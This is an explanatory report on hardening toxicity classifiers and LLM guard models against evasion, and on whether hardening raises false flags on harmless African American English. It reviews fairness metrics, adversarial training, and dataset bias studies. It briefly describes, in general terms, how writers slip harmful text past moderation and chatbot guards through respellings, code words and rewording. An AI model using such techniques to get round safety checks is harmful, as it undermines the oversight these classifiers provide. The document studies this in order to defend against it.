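# Hardening Safety Classifiers Against Evasion and Its Effect on Dialect Fairness

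## How safety classifiers work and what hardening and dialect fairness mean

A safety classifier is a model that scores a piece of text for harm and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Social platforms run them on posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot inputs and outputs. Some people change the wording or spelling of harmful text to get it past a classifier. Developers respond by hardening the classifier, which means changing it so that it still classifies the altered text correctly. But plenty of harmless text also departs from standard spelling and grammar because it is written in a dialect. This raises the question of whether hardening a classifier also makes it flag more harmless dialect text. Most of the research on English concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak.

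### From text to action

A plugin for the forum software Discourse sends posts to Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The plugin flags a post if its score is above a threshold, and it can also show the writer a notice before the post goes up. With the default settings and the standard model, the plugin flags a post that tells a friend "I love you man" with a swear word added for emphasis. Administrators can switch to a second model, built for severe toxicity, and the plugin then doesn't flag it.

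Large platforms have more options at the last step. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A wrong score can therefore lead to anything from a short delay to a deleted post.

Perspective matters here mainly because so many researchers used it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Jigsaw will run the service only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so many older findings describe a tool that will soon be unavailable.

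Now suppose the same person types the same sentence to a chatbot. An input guard scores the sentence before the chatbot's language model receives it, and an output guard scores the reply before the person sees it. The output guard exists because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. Some products use only one of the two. Both are classifiers called guard models, which developers usually build on language models.

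Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, covers most of the well-known guard models of 2026: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety models, and OpenAI's moderation service and gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026, and the AI company Reflection released Iris Content Guard in November. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard come with a fixed list of harm categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral apply a policy that the operator writes in plain language.

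Guard models also differ in how they score text. Shieldstral treats moderation as a yes/no question about the text. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", then converts them into a probability with the standard formula e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). Iris Content Guard returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm, and by default flags a text when any score reaches 0.5.

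Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, set the threshold of each model they tested so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Under that limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best model caught 66.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, nearly matched Iris on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct (88.5% against 88.8%). But it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The limit applies to safe items as a whole, so a model could meet it and still wrongly flag more than 5% of safe text in a particular dialect.

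### Evasion and the ways to harden a classifier

Writers can evade a classifier by changing the spelling of a telltale word, replacing it with a synonym or code word, or rewording the whole message while keeping its meaning. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's systems must adapt to evolving slang and coded language for drug sales.

This is hard for developers because a small change can leave the meaning intact or reverse it. Meta illustrates this with three nearly identical images. One is a misleading post about public health, another is a screenshot of that post, and the last has two small word changes that make the headline accurate. A system that matches too loosely removes the accurate version too, and at Meta's scale that means removing millions of harmless posts. Matching too strictly lets the screenshot through.

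Developers have several families of hardening to choose from:

- Adversarial training alters training texts so that they fool the current classifier, then trains the classifier to give the altered texts the correct labels.
- Certified robustness supplies a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set, such as swapping words for listed synonyms, can alter the verdict on a given text.
- Spelling normalisation converts unusual spellings to dictionary forms before the classifier scores the text.
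- Paraphrase consistency trains the classifier to give similar scores to every text in a paraphrase set, meaning several wordings that the developer treats as having the same meaning.
- Adversarial examples written by people come from writers who look for harmful text that the classifier misses, so that developers can train on it.
- A lower threshold leaves the model as it is and flags texts with lower scores.

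Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form. Write S(x) for the set of altered versions of a text x that ought to keep its label y, f for the classifier and L for the penalty on a wrong answer. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x), y) over the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ in S(x),

so that the classifier learns from the worst version of each text. In practice developers can only search for a bad version, since S(x) is usually too large to check in full. A certificate is stronger and proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). It is a proof of stability only. A classifier that wrongly flags a harmless post can come with a certificate that it will wrongly flag every listed variant too.

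For paraphrases, researchers often report the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's verdict. This also measures only consistency, so a classifier that flagged every text would get a perfect score of zero.

Human-written examples help because they can be harmful without using obvious words. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested classifiers on 3,000 hand-written sentences from an earlier project by Emily Dinan and colleagues. The 300 toxic sentences contained almost no swearing. Developers can also generate training examples by machine. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes earlier classifiers whose developers turned written safety rules into synthetic training data to make the classifiers harder to evade.

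Changing the threshold is the easiest way to harden a classifier. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a small guard that runs locally, reports that the default threshold was enough for some kinds of disguised prompt, but another kind required a much lower one.

### African American English and how researchers find it

Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, use "dialect" to cover regional, national and social varieties, which they describe as differing mainly in spelling, syntax and vocabulary. African American English (AAE) differs in all three from Standard American English (SAE), the prestige variety that most audits use as their baseline. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of work on bias, notes that researchers also call AAE African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Some researchers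 avoid the word "standard". Zhou and colleagues compare AAE with "white-aligned English" because, they argue, no dialect deserves to be called standard.

The grammar has rules that an outsider can easily mistake for errors. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists several, following the linguist Lisa Green. Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly, so "They be waking up too early" describes a pattern, not what they are doing now. SAE needs an adverb such as "usually" to make the same distinction. Copula omission drops a form of "be" where SAE requires one, as in "She tall". "Done" before a verb marks a completed event, as in "you done changed".

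Vocabulary causes a different problem, because members of a group use some words among themselves that would be insulting from an outsider. Zhou and colleagues cite reclaimed slurs, such as "queer" and a respelled form of the n-word, which carry less offensive intent when group members use them. They add that people often swear to show closeness, as in the forum post above. A classifier that receives only the text has no direct information about who is speaking to whom.

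Researchers need many examples of AAE to study how classifiers treat it, but tweets are not labeled by dialect. Many studies rely on a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) that infers dialect from where people tweet. Blodgett and her colleagues started with public tweets from 2013 that carried map coordinates and matched each one to a US Census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Filtering left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from.

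They then fitted a statistical model with one word distribution, or "topic", for each of the four groups. Each tweet gets its own mixture of the four topics, which starts from the user's neighbourhood averages and shifts according to the words in the tweet. The mixture θ comes from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over mixtures) with parameter α·π, where π holds the user's four averages and α = 10 sets how closely the mixture follows them. The fitting procedure repeatedly reassigns each word to a topic based on the current assignments of all the other words. Because the mixture also depends on the tweet's words, a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low AAE score if its words are not typical of AAE.

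The model's output largely matches what linguists already knew about AAE, so the model does detect the dialect, at least across large numbers of tweets. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "sumn" for "something", 30 were more strongly associated with the African American topic. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users whom the model aligned with African American language as in tweets by those it aligned with white language.

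It is much less reliable for single tweets. The authors call their neighbourhood figures only a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics, and stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. For this reason, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) calls the tweets "black-aligned" and avoids claiming that Black people wrote them all.

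The model also works from single words and has no representation of grammar. Habitual "be" and two other AAE constructions were most frequent in tweets with an African American score between 0.7 and 0.8, and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter. The words most typical of the African American topic included internet spellings with no basis in AAE pronunciation, such as swear words with a letter masked. If a dialect score partly tracks swearing, it will correlate with toxicity scores for reasons unrelated to grammar.

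It is also hard to find out what the model misses. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) checked by hand the users the model had identified as African American, but had no such check for African American users it had missed. Studies also use different cut-offs. Davidson and colleagues required an average of at least 0.80 across all of a user's tweets, while Zhou and colleagues, in some experiments, assigned each tweet its most probable dialect. The "AAE tweets" in two studies can therefore be rather different collections.

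### Measuring errors and comparing groups

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that it flags. The dialect gap is the FPR on harmless text in a dialect minus the FPR on harmless text in the standard variety. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, write it as

ΔFPR = FPR(d) − FPR(SAE),

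where d is the dialect. They translated prompts for image generators from SAE into five dialects, which keeps the content roughly constant. One harmless prompt about an unmade bed scored 0.07 in SAE and 0.69 in AAE on a filter with a threshold of 0.5, so the filter flagged only the AAE version.

The following invented counts show how the measures fit together.

| Variety | Harmless texts | Flagged | FPR | Harmful texts | Flagged | Recall |
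|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 900 | 36 | 4% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| AAE | 100 | 14 | 14% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 120 | 96 | 80% |

The dialect gap is 10 percentage points, yet the classifier as a whole meets a 5% limit on false positives. It would still meet the limit if all 50 wrongly flagged texts were in AAE, which would put the FPR for AAE at 50%. The smaller a dialect's share of the test data, the less its errors affect the overall FPR.

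Equalised odds, a fairness criterion that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, requires equal recall and equal FPR across groups. The classifier in the table fails it despite having equal recall, because harmless AAE texts are more than three times as likely to be flagged. A weaker criterion from the same paper, equality of opportunity, compares only the people who deserve the favourable outcome. In moderation, these are the people who wrote something harmless and whose posts should stay up. That is why Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, treat unequal FPRs as a breach of equality of opportunity.

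These measures can mislead. A dialect gap can shrink because the classifier flags more harmless SAE, which doesn't help speakers of either dialect, so studies need to report the FPR on the dialect itself as well as the gap. FPR also depends on correct labels. If annotators wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, flagging it counts as correct, and the measured FPR is lower than the true one.

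Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset labeled for both toxicity and AAE. For one test, they treated every tweet in a sample of Blodgett and colleagues' AAE corpus as harmless, reasoning that hate speech is rare in ordinary conversation. Words from a short list of hate terms appeared in about 2% of those tweets, compared with about 20% in the hate speech datasets, so the assumption is reasonable but not exact.

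Some studies compare authors by race rather than dialect. Zhou and colleagues used tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, so they didn't have to guess it from neighbourhoods. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so they could compare only how often a classifier flagged each group's tweets, assuming that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Because it depends on that assumption, a difference in flag rates is weaker evidence of bias than a difference in FPR.

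### Two distinctions that the terminology blurs

Bias against identity terms differs from bias against dialect. An identity term names a group, as "gay" and "Muslim" do, and a classifier can learn to treat such words as signs of abuse because they often appear in abusive posts. A sentence in SAE can trigger this bias, while a dialect sentence such as "She tall" contains no identity term. Zhou and colleagues measured the two biases separately and also separated slurs and ordinary swear words from neutral group names.

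Identity-term bias and dialect bias also call for different tests. Swapping one identity term for another changes what a sentence is about, so the correct label may change too. A faithful translation from AAE into white-aligned English keeps the meaning, so Zhou and colleagues argue that both versions should get the same label. A classifier that has stopped flagging the word "gay" may still flag habitual "be". Reclaimed slurs involve both kinds of bias, since they name groups and also belong to the speech of particular communities.

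The other source of confusion is the word "adversarial". In adversarial training, as this report uses the term, the adversary is a person or program that alters text to fool the classifier. In adversarial debiasing, it is a second model trained to predict a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation. Xia and colleagues call their method "adversarial training", but it is adversarial debiasing.

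Their system has an encoder H that turns text into numbers, a classifier C that predicts toxicity from those numbers, and an adversary D that predicts from them whether the text is AAE. They first train H and C in the ordinary way. After that they alternate between training D to recognise AAE and training H and C to minimise

α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

The first term rewards correct toxicity predictions. The second rewards the encoder when the adversary's output is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The paper sets α to 0.05 and reports that values that were too high or too low reduced accuracy. This procedure does not alter texts or prepare the classifier for evasion, and ordinary adversarial training does not use dialect labels.

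## Why hardening could raise or lower false positives on dialect

Any effect of hardening on dialect speakers is usually a side effect. A lower flagging threshold, wrong training labels, or a resemblance between evasive and dialect spellings could each raise the false positive rate on harmless dialect text. Training a classifier to ignore differences in wording could lower it. All of these arguments depend on assumptions that may not hold for every classifier.

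### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each of three groups of text. The mean score is 0 for harmless SAE texts, 0.5 for harmless dialect texts, and 2 for disguised harmful texts. To catch more of the disguised texts, the developer lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5.

| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on disguised harmful text | 50% | 69% |
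| FPR on SAE | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| FPR on dialect | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Dialect gap | 4.4 points | 9.2 points |
| Dialect FPR divided by SAE FPR | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The gap between the dialect and SAE FPRs more than doubles, but their ratio falls, so the classifier looks less fair by the difference and fairer by the ratio. The difference seems the better guide here because the classifier now flags about nine more of every 100 harmless dialect texts, compared with about four more of every 100 harmless SAE texts. The ratio falls only because the SAE FPR also rose sharply.

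Lowering the threshold widens the gap between the two false positive rates whenever a larger share of harmless dialect texts than of harmless SAE texts scores between the old threshold and the new one. In this example, that is true as long as the new threshold stays above 0.25, the midpoint between the two means. At 0.25, the classifier would flag 40% of harmless SAE texts. The ratio between the rates is less predictable because it depends on the shape of the distributions. For instance, it would not change if their upper tails shrank exponentially.

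Lowering a fixed model's threshold can never reduce any group's false positive rate (FPR), so the open question is which group's FPR rises more. The argument that it rises more for dialect texts mainly assumes that harmless dialect texts already score higher than other harmless texts. An auditor could refute this argument for a particular classifier by finding that the share of harmless dialect texts scoring between the old and new thresholds is no larger than the share of other harmless texts. The argument also matters little for a classifier such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

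If retraining instead raised the mean score of disguised harmful text from 2 to 2.5 and changed nothing else, recall at the old threshold would reach the same 69% with no new false positives. But retraining may well change other things too.

### Wrong labels

There is evidence that annotators often mark harmless AAE tweets as toxic. Adversarial training on such a tweet teaches the classifier to flag altered versions of it as well as the original, which spreads the annotators' mistake to similar text.

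But correct labels spread in the same way. A harmless AAE tweet with the right label reduces false flags on similar text, so the net effect depends on how often the labels on dialect text are wrong. One could test this by hardening two copies of a classifier, one trained on the original labels and one on labels corrected by AAE speakers. If the dialect FPR rose equally in both, wrong labels would not explain the rise.

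Hardening can also make a classifier keep a label after the input has changed enough to need a different one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this in classifiers of handwritten digits. They looked for small changes that turn one digit into another for human readers, such as altering 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. These changes stayed within the size that developers of robust classifiers usually assume leaves the digit the same. One classifier was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that size, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept the old label after the digit had changed.

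A developer can easily make the same mistake with text by treating every respelling of a slur as equivalent to the slur, which would include the reclaimed forms too. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that always places examples with the same label closer together than examples with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Developers therefore can't expect to define the set S(x) exactly right, but they can avoid known mistakes. The experiments tested only robustness, and the digits weren't associated with any dialect or other social group.

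Biased labels can also teach a classifier to treat AAE as a sign of toxicity, because doing so reduces training error when toxic labels are more common on AAE tweets. Dialect is then a spurious feature, while the harm itself is the core feature. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examines whether adversarial training makes a model rely more on spurious features. In linear regression on simulated data, adversarial training increased this reliance when the attacker's changes were limited in total size (the L1 and L2 norms). When each change was limited separately (the L∞ norm), reliance increased only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

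Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found cases in which the effect reverses. They gave each example a core feature and a spurious one, and measured how easy each feature was to classify by its separability. For a feature with values centred on +μ and −μ and noise of variance σ², separability is

m = μ²/σ².

The researchers trained a linear classifier, shifted the training data in the direction that most hurt the classifier, and trained a second classifier on the shifted data. They then tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The second classifier did worse than the first if the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label in training. Under an L∞ limit on the shift, it could do better than the first if the correlation was moderate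 or the core feature was easier to separate.

Disguised harmful text probably belongs with the bad cases, because people disguise it to make the harm hard to detect, while many dialect words and spellings are easy to see. But Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so placing a real toxicity dataset on their map would be mostly guesswork.

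### Spellings that look alike

Most language models process text in pieces produced by a component called a tokeniser, which usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) give the example of "coffee", which stays whole, and the misspelling "cofee", which is split into "co", "fe" and "e". Such short pieces occur in many unrelated words, so they carry little information about meaning. Spellings that reflect pronunciation, such as "dey" for "they", and slurs with a letter missing can both cause this problem. A model may therefore represent dialect spellings and evasive spellings in similar ways.

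Adding misspelled texts to the training set can raise false positives on dialect if the developer misspells only the harmful ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and 50 of each contain unusual spellings, so an unusual spelling doesn't help predict harm. The developer then adds one misspelled copy of every harmful text. Now 1,050 of the 1,100 texts with unusual spellings are harmful, or 95%, and the classifier can reduce its errors by treating such spellings as a warning sign. If the developer also adds a misspelled copy of every harmless text, the share returns to 50%. Altering only the harmful texts is tempting because people have no reason to disguise harmless ones.

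This could do more damage than a lower threshold. Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, retraining raises the mean score of disguised harmful text from 2 to 2.5 but also raises the mean score of harmless dialect text from 0.5 to 1. With the threshold still at 2, recall rises to 69% and the SAE FPR stays at 2.3%, but the dialect FPR rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. The gap grows to 13.6 points and the ratio to about 7.

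Training on more examples of dialect spelling may not solve the problem. Srivastava and Chiang altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, fine-tuned the language model BERT on between 264 and 26,415 of them, and had it fill in missing words. A few examples helped when individual letters had been changed, but performance soon levelled off. The model needed far more data to handle new words or meanings, but then improved a great deal. This suggests that, with enough examples, a classifier could learn AAE vocabulary better than AAE spellings.

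However, the experiments measured how well a model adapts to nonstandard text and did not test toxicity or fairness. Some of the alterations were also deliberately extreme (one replaced every letter with the next in the alphabet). BERT is much older than today's guard models, although the paper cites later work in which Llama 3 handled altered characters poorly.

Dialect grammar can help test whether false positives rise because dialect spellings resemble evasive misspellings. "She tall" contains only ordinary words in ordinary spelling, so a tokeniser should not break them up. If training against misspellings raised the FPR on sentences like this as much as on respelled ones, the resemblance between spellings could not be the main cause of the increase.

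### Ignoring differences in wording

Hardening could lower false positives on dialect because developers do it to make a classifier's verdict depend on what a text means rather than how it is worded. "She tall" and "She is tall" mean the same thing, so a classifier that ignored wording would give them the same verdict. If it did this for every such pair, the dialect gap on those pairs would be zero.

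For hardening to lower false positives on dialect, the developer has to include dialect among the variations that the classifier should ignore. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. Their program, Morpheus, picks the inflected form of each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence that most increases a model's error. It turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" Speakers of some dialects and learners of English also vary their inflections, and the researchers argue that models should cope with this.

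The researchers tested SpanBERT, a model that answers questions about a passage. On answerable questions, the Morpheus attack cut its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 88.5 to 69.5, a relative drop of 21.5%. The researchers then trained the model further on the original questions and four randomly inflected versions of each, favoring inflections that had caused errors. After one pass through this data, a new attack reduced the score by only 4.65%, and the score on unaltered questions had fallen by less than two points.

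So adversarial training can make a model handle dialect-like variation better with little loss of performance. But this result is about robustness in question answering, and doesn't show that a toxicity classifier would flag harmless AAE less often. The altered questions also didn't closely resemble a real dialect. Native US English speakers judged that a native speaker could have written only about 12% of them, and attributed most of the others to second-language speakers or beginners. Tan and colleagues list the difference between their examples and real speakers' errors as a limitation.

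A classifier that ignores one kind of variation may still be sensitive to a closely related kind. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, borrowed a hardening method to reduce identity-term bias in a toxicity classifier. They swapped identity terms in the training comments and added a penalty to the loss:

λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where x′ is the comment with the swapped term, g is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the 35 terms in the training swaps, the strongest penalty reduced the average difference in toxicity scores from 0.140 to 0.002 on non-toxic comments. For terms that the researchers had held out, the difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. If invariance to "gay" and "straight" transfers so weakly to other identity terms, invariance to misspellings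 may transfer even less to habitual "be".

Equalizing scores can also increase false positives. The original classifier in this study gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Replacing identity terms with a single placeholder gave both sentences 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flagged two harmless sentences instead of one. With the strongest penalty, both scored 0.14, and the classifier correctly flagged neither. Training on dialect pairs could likewise raise or lower false positives. In the threshold example, where the FPRs were 2.3% and 6.7%, it could bring both varieties to 2.3% or both to 6.7%, and the dialect gap would be zero either way. The result depends largely on how the developer chooses the score that a pair should share.

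Garg and colleagues also found that recall fell. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 that the original had caught. One author judged that in 27 of these, swapping the identity term could change whether the comment was toxic, as with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Dialect pairs should mostly avoid this problem, except those with reclaimed slurs.

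If a classifier trained to treat AAE and SAE versions of a text alike still had a large dialect gap on new pairs, that would be the clearest evidence against the invariance argument.

### Results from images and tables

Researchers have studied robustness and fairness together for years in areas other than text. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures of cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, and on cars from 1.8% to 6.1%. It also protected cats less, leaving an error rate under attack of 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars.

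The comparison between classes also depends on the measure. Errors on unaltered pictures rose by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars, but they roughly tripled for both, to 3.4 times their original rate for cars and 3.1 times for cats.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern using a simplified case with an exact solution. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred at θ and −θ, and one is more spread out than the other. Even the best ordinary linear classifier makes more errors on the spread-out class. A robust classifier must also be correct after an attacker moves each example by ε towards the other class in every coordinate. Finding the best robust boundary is equivalent to finding the best ordinary boundary after moving each class's centre by ε towards the other in every coordinate. The resulting boundary is closer to the spread-out class, which raises that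 class's error rate and lowers the compact class's.

Harmless text covers nearly everything people write, so it is plausibly the more spread-out class in moderation. If so, the theorem would suggest that adversarial training raises the overall false positive rate. It would not show whether the rate rises more for dialect writers.

Developers can reduce such disparities if they know which classes to watch. *GF-Score* (2026), a paper on auditing trained models, cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack differed by more than 30 points between classes, and lists several training methods proposed since then. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, giving more weight to struggling classes cut the worst class's error on unaltered images from 33.8% to 22.5%, while average error rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) narrowed the differences by aiming more of the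 training attacks at classes that the model often confuses with others. To do the same for dialect, developers would first need dialect labels.

Studies of protected groups are more relevant to dialect. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They withheld the sex field from the models and compared the predictions for men and women. In a logistic regression model, adversarial training barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much, which went from 18.95 to 18.48 percentage points on unaltered records. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the gap in correct predictions grew from 12.2 to 17.3 points.

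This second measure, which tests equality of opportunity, corresponds more closely to the dialect gap. The increase is at most suggestive, because it is an average over three runs that varied by more than four points, and the same measure rose by less than one point in a small neural network.

Other researchers argue that robustness and fairness support each other. In *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) studied attacks that alter inputs to widen the difference between groups. On a dataset of celebrity photos, small changes increased the difference in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. For some subgroups, an attack on fairness and an attack on accuracy push the model's score in the same direction, so training against one protects against the other. For the remaining subgroups, Chai and Wang prove bounds that depend partly on how far an example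 lies from a similar one in the other group. In their experiments on four datasets, adversarial training also made group differences more stable under attack.

Stable differences can still be large. A classifier with a dialect gap of 10 points both before and after an attack would be perfectly robust in this sense. Rivas and Frank found a similar pattern in their logistic model, where adversarial training removed 85.7% of the increase that an attack caused in the prediction difference but left the original difference nearly intact. The alignment that Chai and Wang describe could therefore hold without any improvement for dialect speakers on ordinary posts.

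*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews ways that methods for improving robustness and fairness can undermine each other. Adversarial training can widen differences between classes, and fairness methods can leave training examples closer to the decision boundary, where attackers can change the classifier's verdict more easily. In moderation, this would mean that a classifier adjusted to accept more AAE might also miss more harmful text written to look like AAE. The review deliberately focuses on negative interactions, though it mentions that positive ones exist, so it is evidence that conflicts occur, but not of how common they are.

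### Why these results may not carry over to dialect

In the image studies, the groups being compared are the labels the classifier predicts, such as "cat". The equivalent comparison in moderation is between errors on harmful text and errors on harmless text. People write both kinds of text in every dialect, and the dialect gap is the difference in errors between harmless texts in different dialects. Adversarial training could therefore make a classifier much worse on harmless text as a whole without changing the gap, or widen the gap while total errors stayed constant.

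Attacks on images and tables also leave group membership unchanged. Rivas and Frank let the attacker shift six numerical fields, such as age and hours worked, but kept every category, including sex, fixed. Edits to text can change its apparent dialect, since dropping "is" from "She is tall" produces a normal AAE sentence. Hardening may therefore train the classifier directly on something close to dialect or avoid it altogether, depending on which edits the developer allows. The theorems about small numerical shifts involve no such choice.

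Toxicity labels are also more subjective than the labels for cat pictures or the income records. Annotators who don't know a dialect may systematically misjudge text written in it, which would bias both the training and test labels.

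## Studies of labelled data and the classifiers trained on it

Two papers in 2019 reported that annotators call AAE tweets toxic far more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on those labels do the same. Most of the follow-up work dates from 2020 to 2022, though a few recent studies examine newer classifiers and language models used to label data. All of these studies measured dialect fairness without testing robustness, so they describe the dialect gap before any hardening.

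### Labels in two widely used datasets

Most of this research relies on two collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and colleagues released the first in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms, and crowdworkers labelled about 25,000 of the results as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released the second in 2018. It combines a large random sample with tweets picked for negative sentiment and offensive words, and crowdworkers labelled its roughly 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

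*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the labels by dialect. It counts a tweet as AAE if Blodgett and colleagues' model gives it a probability of at least 60%, rather than the usual 80%, because the datasets contain few AAE tweets. "Toxic" here combines the hate label with the offensive or abusive one.

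| Dataset | AAE tweets | Toxic, AAE | Toxic, SAE | Hate, AAE | Hate, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | 4% | 6% |
| Founta | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | 21% | 4% |

The Davidson search returned only tweets containing a listed term, which is why toxic labels are common among both the AAE tweets (98%) and the SAE tweets (80%). The 98% therefore doesn't mean that annotators misjudged nearly every AAE tweet. The category "offensive" is also loose. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge the whole tweet in context, but *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the category as covering any text with profanity, harmful or not. On that reading, a friendly tweet with a swear word is correctly labeled, and the mistake occurs when a developer uses the label to decide what to remove.

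Keyword sampling is a weaker explanation for the Founta data, where the difference between dialects is much larger. It may still contribute, since Founta and colleagues chose some of the tweets because they contained offensive words.

### What the classifiers learned

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors by dialect. Among tweets in the Davidson data that annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The equivalent figures for the abusive category in the Founta data were 26.0% and 4.5%.

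Later papers, including the one by Xia and colleagues, often quote the larger number as a plain false positive rate, but it isn't quite the rate at which harmless text is flagged. It is an error rate for a single category, so a hateful tweet that the classifier calls offensive counts as a false positive, even though flagging it would be right. This could matter a lot, because Halevy and colleagues counted more hate labels than non-toxic ones among AAE tweets (4% versus 2% in the Davidson data, and 21% versus 16% in the Founta data).

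Halevy and colleagues point out that the FPR is a poor guide to bias in these datasets because so few AAE tweets are labelled non-toxic. In their test split of the Davidson data, only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets, or about 13, are labelled non-toxic, so one more error raises the FPR by almost eight points.

The results for missed tweets are firmer because the data contain many tweets labelled toxic. Sap and colleagues' classifier for the Davidson data wrongly labelled 7.9% of toxic white-aligned tweets as non-toxic, but only 1.1% of toxic AAE tweets. A classifier that flags both toxic and non-toxic tweets more often when they are in AAE is probably giving AAE higher scores in general. In that case, lowering the threshold tends to widen the dialect gap.

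Both 2019 teams also ran their classifiers on large collections of tweets without toxicity labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* trained a simple classifier based on word counts on each of five datasets. The classifier trained on the Davidson data called 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. The one trained on the Founta data called 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. The difference was smaller for a dataset about harassment (3.2% and 2.3%), and it reversed in one dataset's racism category, which the classifier almost never used for either group.

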